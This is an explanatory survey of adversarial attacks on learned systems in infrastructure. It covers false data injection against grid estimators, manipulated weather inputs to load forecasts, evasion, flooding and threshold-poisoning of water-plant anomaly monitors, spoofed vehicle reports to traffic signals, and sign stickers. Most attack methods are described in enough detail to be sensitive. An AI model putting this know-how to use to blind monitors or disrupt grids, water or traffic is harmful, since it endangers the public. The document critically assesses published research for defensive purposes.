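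In larger grids, most buses connect to only a few others, which helps the attacker. Liu and colleagues simulated standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses and found an attack on each that needed only four meters. A bus at the end of a single line would explain this number, since the line has a flow meter at each end and the two buses it connects each have a power meter. An attacker typically needed about 10 meters to put a chosen error into one chosen angle while leaving all the other estimates correct. On the largest grid, this always took fewer than 40 of the 1,122 meters.

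These low numbers apply to an attacker who can choose the meters. An attacker who controlled a random set needed between 30% and 70% of the grid's meters for a reasonable chance of success. Computing power is no obstacle, since a PC found the four-meter attack on the 300-bus grid in about a tenth of a second.

The need to know H is a more serious obstacle. The matrix changes whenever a line fails or is taken out for maintenance, and normally only the control centre has the current version. The meters are also often in guarded substations. Liu and colleagues add that their linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids and that an experienced operator might notice something odd. They conclude that the attacks "do not pose immediate threats" to power grids, which matters when a later paper cites theirs as proof of danger.

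Recent research still assumes a powerful attacker. In *ROAM*, Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026) assume one who fully knows the estimator's checks and the generators' parameters and can read every measurement (491 on their 118-bus grid). They test a moving target defence that keeps changing which label belongs to which sensor. Like other white-box assumptions, theirs is more useful for testing a defence than for judging how likely an attack is.

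The attacker targets automatic generation control, the system that adjusts generators to hold the grid's frequency steady. The attacker has to falsify the data gradually, because limits on how fast power and frequency readings may change would expose a sudden jump.

### Attacks on learned detectors and estimators

A learned detector can sometimes catch false data that satisfy the physics. In the three-bus example, the attack makes bus 2 appear to draw 1.0 instead of 1.2. That value is consistent with the equations, but a model trained on years of readings might flag it as unlikely for six on a winter evening. The attacker then has to get past both the physics check and the detector.

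The standard attacks on image classifiers work poorly on grid data. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a task force of the engineering society IEEE, compares the effects of the fast gradient sign method on images and grid data. A stronger perturbation to an image soon fools the classifier while hardly changing the picture. In grid data, the residual grows with the perturbation and crosses the alarm threshold before the attack fools the learned detector often enough to be useful.

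In the three-bus grid, the method's three changes would have to cancel around the loop for the data to stay consistent. Each change is either +ε or −ε, and three such numbers cannot add up to zero, so every version of the attack leaves a mismatch of at least ε.

Researchers have got round this by adapting a more flexible method, the Carlini and Wagner attack. They start from false data that already pass the residual check and search for an adjustment that also evades the learned detector. In the linear model, an adjustment that leaves the residual unchanged must have the form Hc′, so the attacker ends up with a different false state, c + c′, which may no longer serve the purpose of the attack. In the example, the attacker wanted to shift the angle at bus 2 by 0.01 to hide an overload. If the largest shift that evades the detector is 0.004, the operator sees a flow of 0.96, which is still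 above the limit of 0.95.

Zografopoulos and colleagues report the same trade-off from existing studies. Attacks that fool the detector more often generally preserve less of the original false data's effect. An attack's success rate therefore means little unless we also know how much of the intended error survived. The trade-off doesn't make learned detectors safe, because an attacker who can watch one for months may learn its limits, and the task force warns that grid monitoring gives attackers plenty of time to do so.

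A neural network can also replace the estimator by learning to turn readings directly into a state. False data of the form Hc would still work on an accurate network, because the falsified readings match a possible state of the grid. For some readings, a tiny change might also move the network's estimate a long way. But if the control centre still calculates the residual, it should catch an attack that exploits this, because readings that have barely changed will not fit a very different state. Dropping the residual check is therefore much riskier than replacing the estimator.

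### Weather data that mislead a load forecast

An attacker may be able to manipulate a load forecast without touching the grid's own data. Demand depends on temperature, which forecasters mostly get from outside weather services. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) tested an attacker who could change only those temperatures. The attacker knew the type of model in use but not its parameters, and knew nothing about the grid.

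Chen and colleagues trained three types of neural network on hourly Swiss demand, which ranged from about 6,500 to 9,500 megawatts, and on weather forecasts for Swiss cities. With true temperatures, the average forecasting error was between 1.5% and 1.7%. The attacker estimated the model's gradient by slightly raising and lowering one temperature and comparing the two forecasts. This requires access to the model's forecasts, which Chen and colleagues consider realistic where a company sells forecasting as a service. An attacker without such access trained a copy of the model on historical data.

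When the attacker could change each temperature by up to 4°F (2.2°C), the average error rose to between 9% and 13%. A change of only 1°F moved the forecast by more than 500 megawatts at some hours. The networks appear to have been much more sensitive to temperature than real demand, which presumably doesn't change that much over half a degree Celsius. Attacks computed on the copy did slightly less damage than those based on queries, but the conditions were still close to a best case for the attacker, because the copy was trained on the same data as the original.

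To test the effects of a bad forecast, Chen and colleagues simulated seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts. A program used the forecast to decide a day in advance which generators to run, with a reserve of 3%. On the day, only those generators were available to meet the real demand. At a demand of 8,000 megawatts, the reserve is about 240 megawatts, but the attack could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts. Over ten weeks, the two attacks led to load shedding (deliberately disconnecting customers to balance supply and demand) on 27% and 31% of days. On at least 85% of days, the running generators could not raise their output fast enough to follow demand.

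Raising the forecast did less harm. It made the program start unneeded generators, and on some days the extra cost reached four to five times the normal cost of an hour's operation, about $72,000.

This simulation treated Switzerland as a single customer with no power lines. A follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), added a network of 14 buses with a separate forecast for each place where customers draw power. Generating capacity was more than 1.5 times the yearly peak, and with correct forecasts no customer lost power. An attacker who knew the layout of the grid and could change temperature data by up to 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Falsifying the forecast for a single location was enough on more than 40 days. Attackers who didn't know the layout and chose locations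 at random also caused load shedding, but they had to falsify more forecasts.

Chen and colleagues also give a one-day example on a 118-bus grid, in which the attacker falsified a few local forecasts. The resulting plan switched off several generators, which overloaded lines and caused lost load. Because the example covers only one day, it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen.

In these simulations, customers lose power while generators stand idle, because the plan from the day before is final. Real operators can revise it as newer forecasts arrive, which happens every hour at ERCOT. Staff would see demand running 1,000 megawatts above the forecast during the morning, and could start fast gas turbines or buy from neighbouring countries. The attack would still cost money, perhaps a lot, but load shedding on a quarter of days is hard to believe. The risk is greater where a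 forecast triggers action automatically, as in the Swiss autopilot for buying control energy, and where reserves are already low.

Counting days also doesn't show the size of the loss. A day when the operator disconnects one village for an hour counts the same as a day when half the country loses power.

### Agents that switch lines and set voltages

TenneT built GridOptions for rerouting power around overloaded lines. This task involves choosing from an enormous number of switch settings, which makes it attractive for reinforcement learning. Researchers mostly train reinforcement learning agents for it in Grid2Op, the simulator used in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, where an agent has to keep a grid running for as long as possible.

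False readings can make this kind of agent cause the overload it is supposed to prevent. In the same three-bus grid, line 1–2 might actually be carrying only 0.9, below its limit of 0.95. If the attacker shifts the angle reading at bus 2 the other way, by −0.01, the flow appears to the agent to be 1.0. If the agent responds by opening line 1–2, line 1–3 has to carry all the power for buses 2 and 3, which is 1.7, nearly twice its limit.

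Calculating the new flows before switching would rule out this action, because even the false readings imply far too much power on line 1–3. GridOptions runs calculations like this before it proposes a plan, but an agent that chooses switching actions directly from the readings lacks this protection.

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) attacked agents trained for line switching and for voltage control. The attack software sat between the simulated grid and the agent, where it could see the true state and change what the agent received, but could not operate any equipment. In 24-hour tests, the attacks left lines overloaded for more than eight hours. The paper compared the attacks with random noise of the same overall size, which is the right test because an agent that fails under such noise can fail without an attacker.

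To keep voltages within a safe band, the voltage agents set the output of generators and of the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. If an attacker lowers the reported voltage in one area, an agent that is working properly will raise the real voltage as far as the equipment and any other limits allow.

Some research on "adversaries" in Grid2Op studies attacks that disconnect power lines rather than falsify data. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) trained agents against such an opponent on grids of 36 substations and 59 lines. The agents received true readings. Learning to cope with the loss of a line is useful, but it does not show that an agent will notice when falsified data make a connected line appear disconnected.

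Agents can also control demand, for instance by deciding when a building's batteries charge. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) considers attacks that change the load on the grid by falsifying what such agents observe. One building hardly matters to a national grid, but a thousand buildings running copies of the same agent might, because one false price or weather forecast could change their demand at the same moment.

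### Learned load shedding

When a grid becomes unstable, disconnecting some customers can keep the power on for the rest, if the operator chooses the right ones. In *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025) trained a model to help with this choice when an attacker causes the instability. The attacker reads a value in one part of the grid and uses it to change a value in another, creating a feedback loop that makes the whole system swing more and more widely.

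In a simulation of a 14-bus grid, two attacks both wrote to bus 9 but read from different places. Disconnecting the load at bus 6 stopped one attack and made the other worse. Traditional schemes use a fixed list of customers to disconnect first, so they would sometimes help the attacker.

The model uses ten seconds of grid data to predict, for each load, whether disconnecting it would restore stability. In testing, 95% of the choices it labelled safe were safe. It found only 68% of the safe choices because Tackett and colleagues had set it to be cautious, which is sensible, since missing a safe option does much less harm than recommending a dangerous one.

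These figures come from simulated data that nobody had falsified to mislead the model. The paper assumes that the attacker already controls at least two points in the grid and that the defender doesn't know which. Such an attacker might also alter some of the data that the model receives, to make a dangerous choice look safe. If that worked, the operator, or an automatic system acting on the model's advice, would make the instability worse. Until someone tests this, the 95% accuracy applies only to attackers who don't try to mislead the model.

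The results are also somewhat uncertain because the simulator failed on some combinations of attack and load, and Tackett and colleagues left those cases out. If it failed more often during violent instabilities, the remaining cases would be easier than the real problem. All of the researchers are also affiliated with the company that makes the simulator.

### From a wrong number to a blackout

Every figure for lost load, cost or overload in this section comes from simulation. Haider and colleagues connected their defence to a real-time hardware simulator, which tests its speed better, but the grid was still a model. Most of the attack studies also leave out how a real grid would respond. Liu and colleagues, for example, measured errors in the estimate but did not model how an operator would act on them.

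Protection relays are the most important part of that response. A relay measures the current on its own line and opens a breaker if the current is dangerously high. It doesn't use the control centre's estimate, so false data sent there will not affect it. An overload that lasts for hours in a simulation would probably end sooner on a real grid, with a relay disconnecting the line before it is damaged.

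Disconnecting a line protects the line but may not protect the customers. Suppose a relay disconnects line 1–2, which carries 1.0 in the first three-bus example. Line 1–3 then has to carry 1.8, almost twice its limit. If its relay disconnects it too, buses 2 and 3 both lose power. A simulation without relays can therefore exaggerate the damage to equipment and miss how a local overload spreads.

Operators also make the outcome less certain, because they may catch the false data or trust them. They can call a substation, compare the estimate with a second source or disregard a forecast that has been wrong all morning. They are much less likely to do so when the numbers agree, and false data of the form Hc are designed to agree. The attacker also has to keep the false data consistent as the real grid changes. If a crew takes a line out of service at noon and the attacker still uses the morning's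 H, the residual will start to grow.

A successful attack might well cause no visible harm for a long time. Operators run a grid so that it can survive the loss of any one large component, and false data can use up that margin without causing an outage. Customers would lose power only when a generator or line failed for some ordinary reason, and investigators would then have to work out why the grid had not survived a fault it should have withstood.

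## Can attackers blind the learned monitors in water plants?

A grid's state estimator compares readings with equations that engineers know in advance. Equations for a whole water plant, with its pumps, filters and chemical doses, are harder to write down, so researchers often train a monitor on recorded readings instead. An attacker may want this monitor to raise no alarm while the plant comes to harm, or to raise so many false alarms that operators stop reacting. A monitor can withstand one of these attacks and fail completely against the other, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show how well it resists each.

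### The test beds

Much of the evidence comes from three test beds. SWaT is a real multistage purification plant built for security research, and WADI is a physical model of the network that distributes water to consumers. BATADAL is a simulated distribution network from a competition between attack detection methods. In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) note that most security studies of water supply and treatment rely on SWaT or WADI. A result may therefore depend on a peculiarity of one of these two small installations.

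*FEVA-ICS*, a benchmark by Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues presented in June 2026, uses data from SWaT and BATADAL. Its SWaT data contain 449,920 records of 51 sensors and actuators, and about 12% of the records were made during attacks on the plant. Its BATADAL data contain 4,178 records of 44 sensors and actuators, and about 10% of the records come from attacks whose start and end times are only roughly labelled.

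### How a monitor decides that something is wrong

Suppose a monitor for the small town's tank has learned that the level rises by 1.67 cm a minute while the pump runs. Every minute it predicts the next reading from the last one and calculates

error = |reported level − predicted level|.

The monitor raises an alarm if the error exceeds 0.5 cm. If an attacker freezes the reading while the pump runs, the error is 1.67 cm and the alarm sounds within a minute.

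A more patient attacker reports a rise of just under 1.2 cm a minute, which keeps the error a little below the threshold. The pump starts at 1 metre, and the reported level reaches the stopping point of 3 metres after almost three hours. By then the true level is about 3.8 metres, in a tank with 4-metre walls. If the attacker keeps this gap while the tank empties, the tank will overflow the next time it fills. The monitor has delayed the overflow by one cycle without giving any warning. A lower threshold would delay it further, but ripples and sensor noise would then cause more false alarms.

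Most real monitors track many readings at once over a window of successive records. Some predict the next reading, as in this example. Others are autoencoders, networks that compress a window of readings into a few numbers and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal data reconstructs unfamiliar combinations badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm. Supervised classifiers learn to separate normal records from attacks, but they need labelled examples of both, which real plants seldom have.

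A monitor with a short window can miss a slow drift, as the tank's monitor can, because the drift looks normal at every moment. Most of the monitors that Ghosh and colleagues tested used windows of only four records.

### Fourteen monitors and a 1% shift

In the benchmark, the attacker sits between the sensors and the PLC and can alter readings but not commands to pumps and valves. The attacker doesn't know what type of model the monitor uses or how it prepares its data, but can submit readings and see whether they cause an alarm.

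Ghosh and colleagues designed an attack called CorrShift for this situation. It takes a batch of successive records, 60 for SWaT and 8 for BATADAL, and raises one sensor's readings by 1% of that sensor's range (4 cm for a level sensor that covers 4 metres). It then shifts every other sensor's readings by 1% of that sensor's own range, up if they usually rise with the first sensor's readings and down if they usually fall as those rise. It submits the altered batch to the monitor, repeats the process with different starting sensors, and keeps the version that caused the most wrong answers. An answer is wrong if the monitor raises no alarm for a record made during an attack or raises one for a normal record.

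The table gives the results for all 14 monitors. The last column is calculated from the published figures and the share of attack records in the data.

| Monitor | Test bed | Accuracy, before → under attack | Attacks caught, before → under attack | Normal records flagged under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SWaT | 98.5% → 0% | 98% → 0% | 100% |
| Support vector machine | SWaT | 96.0% → 12.1% | 85% → 100% | 100% |
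| Naive Bayes | SWaT | 84.4% → 50.2% | 85% → 0% | 43% |
| One-class support vector machine | SWaT | 96.0% → 12.4% | 69% → 0% | 86% |
| Decision tree | SWaT | 84.7% → 0% | 93% → 0% | 100% |
| Neural network with smoothing filter | SWaT | 97.8% → 67.4% | 85% → 98% | 37% |
| Autoencoder | SWaT | 81.6% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% |
| Deep neural network | SWaT | 91.4% → 0.6% | 70% → 0% | 99% |
| Convolutional network | SWaT | 99.7% → 0% | 99% → 0% | 100% |
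| Naive Bayes, adversarially trained | SWaT | 84.4% → 0% | 85% → 0% | 100% |
| Decision tree | BATADAL | 68.3% → 0.2% | 51% → 0% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours | BATADAL | 78.0% → 3.8% | 55% → 37% | 100% |
| Kernel regression | BATADAL | 70.2% → 0.1% | 63% → 0% | 100% |
| Decision tree, adversarially trained | BATADAL | 67.1% → 26.3% | 59% → 37% | 75% |

Ten of the 14 monitors missed practically every attack. All of them also raised far too many false alarms, flagging at least 37% of normal records.

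Ghosh and colleagues say that the support vector machine kept some robustness, possibly because it had overfitted to particular patterns. A simpler explanation is that it flagged everything, since it caught every attack but its accuracy of 12.1% equals the share of attack records in the data. Operators would soon switch off a monitor that raised constant alarms, even though no attacker could hide from it.

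The neural network with a smoothing filter did best, and it too failed mainly by raising false alarms. It caught more attacks than before, but it flagged 37% of normal records, up from about 0.5%. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the filter dampens the perturbation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because if every reading is 1% too high, so is their average. The filter's length may matter more. The filter combines 101 successive records, while the attack can change its shifts every 60, so the filter mixes shifts from different batches. If this is the reason, an attacker who kept the same shifts for longer might do better.

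Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs, helped one monitor but not the other. The ordinary decision tree caught no attacks, while the trained one caught 37% but also flagged three quarters of normal records. The trained naive Bayes monitor did worse than the ordinary version. Its accuracy, precision and recall before the attack match the ordinary version's to every published digit, so the training may have had no effect on it, or someone may have copied the figures.

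The four BATADAL monitors were poor even before any attack, when only 12% to 25% of their alarms were real. Their failure under attack is therefore weak evidence about monitors that an operator would want to use.

### Reasons for caution about the zeros

An accuracy of zero means that the monitor was wrong about every record, including hundreds of thousands of normal ones. It would be surprising if a 1% shift did this to so many types of model, and the published description of the algorithm may explain it. The algorithm records its best result but does not reset that record between batches. A program that followed the description literally could find a very successful batch early on and then substitute those altered readings for every later batch. The monitor would then receive old readings instead of current ones shifted by 1%. The description also shifts the starting sensor twice, so it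 moves by 2% instead of 1%. The released code may have neither error, but someone should check it before relying on the zeros.

The attacker must also be able to query the monitor. Ghosh and colleagues give no total number of queries, but their method submits each batch once for every sensor it may alter. On SWaT, this means somewhat fewer than 51 queries per batch, because the attack does not alter the on-off actuators. At one record a second, a batch covers one minute.

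In a working plant, an attacker who sent altered readings to the monitor and set off an alarm could not go back and try another version for the same minute, and the alarm might already have alerted someone. The attacker would need a private copy of the monitor, perhaps from the vendor or a compromised server, and enough computing power to finish each search before the readings were out of date. So although the attack counts as black-box, the access it requires is not much easier to get than white-box access.

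The attacker could instead train a substitute on similar data. For nine of the 14 monitors, a small neural network trained this way agreed with the original on at least 98% of records, but such copies were less useful for attacking the originals. When Ghosh and colleagues calculated perturbations on a copy of the random forest, the original still caught about 71% of attacks. That test limited changes to attack records to only 0.1% of the range, but raising the limit to 10% hid hardly any more attacks.

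### A low transfer rate that may mean the opposite

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether readings altered to fool one monitor would fool another. Readings altered for the deep neural network succeeded 90% of the time against the random forest, but those altered for the SWaT decision tree succeeded only 12.14% of the time against the convolutional network. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer badly from monitors that use windows to monitors that examine one moment at a time.

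But 12.14% is again the share of attack records. A monitor that labelled every record normal would have exactly this error rate, because it would miss every attack and raise no false alarms. CorrShift and the fast gradient sign method are very different attacks, yet both gave this figure to four decimal places, which is hard to explain unless the monitor was labelling every record normal. If so, the transferred readings hid every attack, and what looks like a failed attack was a complete success for an attacker who wants to avoid raising an alarm.

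The published rate does not separate missed attacks from false alarms, so this is an inference. If it is correct, using several monitors with different kinds of window would protect a plant less than Ghosh and colleagues suggest.

### Concealment with other kinds of access

A 2020 study by Erba, Taormina and colleagues, *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, had already examined how to hide attacks while respecting a plant's physical limits. It used BATADAL and WADI and included both white-box and black-box attacks. According to Ghosh and colleagues, who cite the study, it assumed that the attacker knew the type of model and how the monitor prepared its data. That assumption is plausible for a commercial product with public documentation, but less so for a monitor that a utility built itself.

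CorrShift uses correlations in place of the plant's physics, and the two can differ. The tank's inflow, outflow and level must satisfy an exact equation at every moment, while a correlation only shows that two readings tend to move together. A separate check based on the equation might catch what the learned monitor misses.

An attacker could calculate one perturbation in advance and use it on many different readings, instead of searching for a new one every minute. The constrained attack from Nishad and colleagues can find such "universal" perturbations, and it can learn the relations between readings from data. Across datasets from several fields, including cyber-physical systems, its success rate was between 3 and 48 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. The attacker needs the monitor's internal details only once, to calculate the perturbation. For a live plant,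 this seems more practical than making dozens of queries a minute, if the attacker can get a copy of the model.

Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, studied an attacker who delays messages between a PLC and the equipment it controls without changing their contents. They used a physical rig that mixes liquids from two tanks in a third, not a water plant, though the paper presents the attack as a threat to water treatment. The attacker targets AI and also uses it, in the form of two reinforcement-learning programs. One chooses when to act and for how long, and the other chooses which messages to delay. Both are rewarded for disturbing the process and for avoiding detection.

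Pasikhani and colleagues trained the attackers in a simulation, then tested them on the rig against five neural-network monitors. The cautious strategy caused errors of about 3% in the quantities the system was meant to hold steady, and the aggressive one about 9%. The errors are small, but the attack is designed to wear out valves and spoil products over a long time.

How well it stayed hidden depended heavily on what the attacker knew.

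| Attacker's knowledge | Attacks caught by the five monitors |
|---|---|
| None (messages delayed at random) | 84–99% |
| No knowledge of the monitor, trained attacker | 69–70% |
| Types of monitor likely to be in use, data from a similar process and sometimes a noisy alarm signal | 28–37% |
| Full knowledge of the monitor | 0.1% or less |

The trained attackers in the table used the cautious strategy. The result in the second row is hard to interpret because only about half of the monitors' alarms were correct in that test, compared with at least 82% when messages were delayed at random. An attacker who delays a few messages has no obvious way to make undisturbed traffic look suspicious. The final tests also used newly trained monitors and different plant conditions, which may have caused some of the errors the paper attributes to the attacker.

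Access is a bigger obstacle than knowledge, because the attacker needs a position on the link between the controller and its equipment. An insider or a contractor could get that access. The attack makes most sense for a patient saboteur who wants the harm to look like ordinary wear.

Training the monitors on the attack raised the share of attacks they caught when the attacker had full knowledge, but only to between 5% and 8%. One of the paper's appendix tables contains leftover citation code of a kind that chatbots produce, which suggests careless preparation, so the figures need an independent check.

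### Flooding the control room

Flooding operators with false alarms is less demanding than hiding an attack, because the alarms can come at almost any time, while hiding an attack requires the monitor to be wrong at particular moments. FEVA-ICS is consistent with this, since the two monitors that best resisted concealment still flagged 37% and 100% of normal records. Flooding can also affect monitors that check rules about the plant. Moradpoor and colleagues cite an earlier attack on SWaT that raised false alarms by up to 80% in monitors whose rules came from plant data.

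Flooding staff with alarms risks exposing the attack, because a monitor that starts flagging a third of all records will get someone's attention, and a good engineer might find the altered readings. In a busy plant, though, staff may well conclude that the software is faulty and turn it off until the vendor can look at it. During that time, the attacker no longer needs to calculate perturbations because no monitor is running.

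FEVA-ICS changes its goal from record to record, suppressing alarms during attacks and triggering false ones at other times. A real attacker would rarely want both at once, since many false alarms just before an attack could bring more people into the control room. Reporting the two goals as separate tests, with one figure for missed attacks and another for false alarms, would be more useful.

### Poisoning the training data

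An attacker can also mislead a monitor by corrupting the labels in its training data. Moradpoor and colleagues tested this on a simulated chlorination plant that uses hot water in place of chlorine. They trained monitors on 96,000 records of readings such as temperature, tank level and pump voltage, each labelled as normal or as an attack. They then reversed up to 70% of the labels.

One monitor used logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Trained on correct labels, it missed 12 of 11,993 attacks in the test data. It missed all of them after random reversal of training labels, and 9,683 after targeted reversal, which changed the labels of the records farthest from the model's dividing line. Random reversal mainly added false alarms at first and did little harm until about half the labels were wrong. Beyond that point, failure is expected because the model is learning mostly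 from wrong labels. Targeted reversal did damage at lower percentages, mainly by making the monitor miss attacks.

This attacker needs write access to the labelled training files, at the supplier or in the operator's data team. Even then, a basic check of the data should reveal tens of thousands of reversed labels. The test also differed greatly from normal conditions at a waterworks, because about half of its records were attacks.

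Many monitors learn only from normal data and have no labels to reverse, but an attacker may be able to poison them through the live sensors. Suppose the operator retrains the tank's monitor every month and sets the threshold 20% above the largest error of the past month. If the threshold starts at 0.5 cm and the attacker produces errors just below it each month, it rises to nearly 0.6 cm, then 0.72 cm, and reaches almost 1.8 cm after seven retrainings. The attacker can then freeze the reading while the pump runs, because the resulting error of 1.67 cm no longer triggers an alarm.

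This attack takes seven months and works only if nobody looks at the rising threshold, but the retraining program treats each step as ordinary sensor noise. Moradpoor and colleagues cite earlier research in which two poisoning algorithms succeeded against neural-network monitors for SWaT, so monitors more complex than a simple threshold are also vulnerable.

Moradpoor and colleagues also altered readings after training, by between 5% and 30% of their range. Their best monitor, a neural network, became much worse at separating attacks from normal operation. Alterations this large would be easier to notice than the 1% changes in FEVA-ICS.

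### From the monitor to the pump

These experiments all tested attacks on monitors. The simulated chlorination plant and the mixing rig both used conventional controllers, so the results do not show how a learned controller for pumps or chemical doses would respond to false readings.

The FEVA-ICS attacker changes data before they reach the PLC, so a shift intended to blind the monitor would also affect control. Ghosh and colleagues used recorded data, which cannot show how the plant would react. With the simple on-off rule, a 4 cm error in the measured tank level would make the pump stop 4 cm too early or too late. A controller with the high gain of 1.8 from the earlier example could turn the same error into a deviation of 36 cm if the attacker reversed the error's sign at every control step. A learned controller might react as strongly in some states and hardly at all in others.

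Chemical dosing has a further weakness because the effect of a dose can be measured only downstream, after a delay. A learned dosing controller might therefore estimate the required dose from readings of the incoming water. Suppose the correct dose is 2 units and a false reading makes the model estimate 2.5. If the controller uses only the incoming readings, it adds 25% too much for as long as the attack lasts. If it also corrects the dose using a downstream sensor, the error shrinks once the treated water arrives there. To prevent that correction, the attacker has to falsify the downstream sensor too and keep both readings consistent with what the monitor expects.

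## Can false signals mislead traffic lights and vehicles?

A traffic light may take its data from passing cars, and a self-driving car takes its data from signs and from light reflected off whatever is ahead. An attacker can therefore supply false data from a parked car or the roadside. At a water plant, by contrast, an attacker usually has to get into the network or handle the equipment to falsify readings.

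### One false car at a junction

In a connected-vehicle system, cars radio their position and speed to a roadside computer, which uses the reports to time the lights. The US Department of Transportation sponsored one such system, the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), which cut total delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions in Arizona and California. I-SIG estimates when each car will arrive, then searches for the signal plan with the least total delay, rather than using a learned controller.

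*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examined how much harm one car could do by sending false messages. (This is not the team that attacked load forecasts.) Every message carries a digital signature, but the signature proves only which device sent it. An owner who has tampered with the device can therefore send a false position with a valid signature.

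A single car can matter to I-SIG, even though the system typically plans for more than a hundred at a junction, because the developers limited how many stages ahead it plans. They did this because the computer has to finish planning within the shortest permitted green light, usually 5 to 7 seconds. A short plan may not have room for every car, so the software first finds the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, then chooses the one with the least delay among those.

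Suppose the main road is next to get a green, its real cars need 6 seconds to clear, and ten cars are waiting on the side road. A false signal indicates that another car will arrive on the main road in 30 seconds. If the plan allows only one green per road, the software must hold the main road's green for 30 seconds to serve this nonexistent car. Each of the ten side-road cars then waits an extra 24 seconds, a total of four minutes. A longer plan could let the side road go after 6 seconds and serve the nonexistent car in a second main-road green.

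Chen and colleagues simulated all the options for false data and found that a single car could raise total delay by as much as 68.1%. They add that this would leave traffic 23.4% worse off than without I-SIG. That figure seems to have been calculated by combining the simulated loss with the saving in the road tests (1.681 × 0.734 = 1.234), rather than observed at a junction.

A faster computer would remove the need for the shortcut, but I-SIG has a second weakness. It works poorly without data on nearly all the cars, and it may take 25 to 30 years before 95% of them carry the radio. Until then, the software has to estimate where the other cars are from those that do report. A false report of a car standing 100 metres back from the light could lead the software to infer a whole queue in front of it.

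Chen and colleagues simulated the attack's effect on traffic, using car counts from an hour of video of a real junction. With one attacking car parked nearby, queues in the left-turn lanes spilled over and blocked the lanes beside them. During the jam, 22% of cars took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

The harm is delay rather than collisions. The software still never gives conflicting directions a green light at the same time, and the signal hardware enforces a minimum and maximum duration for each green light.

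I-SIG's code is public, so an attacker can study how it works. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, also used I-SIG as their test case, but assumed an attacker who has no access to the control logic and learns a substitute for it, as in the transfer attacks described earlier.

### Thirty drivers who claim to be three hundred

In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) simulated 493 cars on a road network based on Monaco, with reinforcement-learning controllers running the signals at 30 junctions. Thirty randomly chosen drivers worked together to shorten their own trips. At each junction, a colluding car could hide itself or claim to be up to ten cars. The colluders did not know the signals' policies and used reinforcement learning to learn when to lie.

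| Behaviour of the 30 colluders | Their average wait | Other drivers' average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 15.3 s | 25.3 s |
| Always claim to be ten cars | 2.0 s | 37.6 s |
| Trained to lie | 1.2 s | 40.9 s |

The trained colluders hardly waited at lights, while everyone else waited about 62% longer. The 62% figure is imprecise. When Qu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random groups of colluders, the other drivers' average wait had a standard deviation of almost 13 seconds, so the difference between 37.6 and 40.9 seconds could easily be due to chance.

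With the simplest lie, always claiming to be ten cars, colluders cut their wait by 87%, and training raised this only to 92.5%. This weakens one of the paper's suggested defences, frequent updates to the signals' policies. Qu and colleagues argue that colluders need time to learn a policy, and that 1,000 training runs could take at least a year on real roads. But a driver who always claims to be ten cars needs no training, and the lie should work on almost any controller that gives longer queues more green time. Stricter certification of the cars' radios addresses the cause, because a driver needs several certificates to pass as several cars.

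The attack also requires many false cars. The 30 colluders could report up to 270 cars that did not exist, more than half the number of real ones. This cut their average trip from 83 to 69 seconds. Few private drivers would tamper with a radio to save 14 seconds, though a taxi or delivery firm might. As more drivers joined, each one saved less time because they increasingly competed for the same green lights.

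Neither study shows that machine learning makes a junction easier to fool. Both controllers fail because they treat cars' reports as true, and Qu and colleagues did not test a conventional controller on the same roads. Comparing the 68.1% and 62% figures doesn't answer the question either, because the first measures the delay of all traffic at one junction and the second measures the waiting time of honest drivers across a network.

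Chen and colleagues recommend checking vehicles' reports against sensors that the road operator controls. Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, combine these roadside sensors with traffic invariants, which are relations that hold in real traffic. If a car reports that it is stopped in a lane where a roadside sensor detects no vehicle, either the report or the sensor is wrong.

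### Stickers on road signs

Many cars read road signs with a camera and a neural network, then show the driver the speed limit or a stop warning, and some can also act on what they read. An attacker can try to hide a real sign from the camera by adding a printed pattern, or make the camera detect a sign that is not there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs. Most later research attacked academic models instead.

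In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published methods for hiding signs on four car models as sold. They could not see inside the cars' software, so they computed the patterns for each method on two publicly available machine-learning models and relied on the patterns also working on the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs (one car did both), which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model. They tested each combination in three drives on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

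In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign detection, it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. The method with the best reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had claimed success on an unnamed commercial one. One of the methods that worked had a reported rate of only 18.9%. Transfer rates between research models therefore did not reliably predict which cars an attack would fool.

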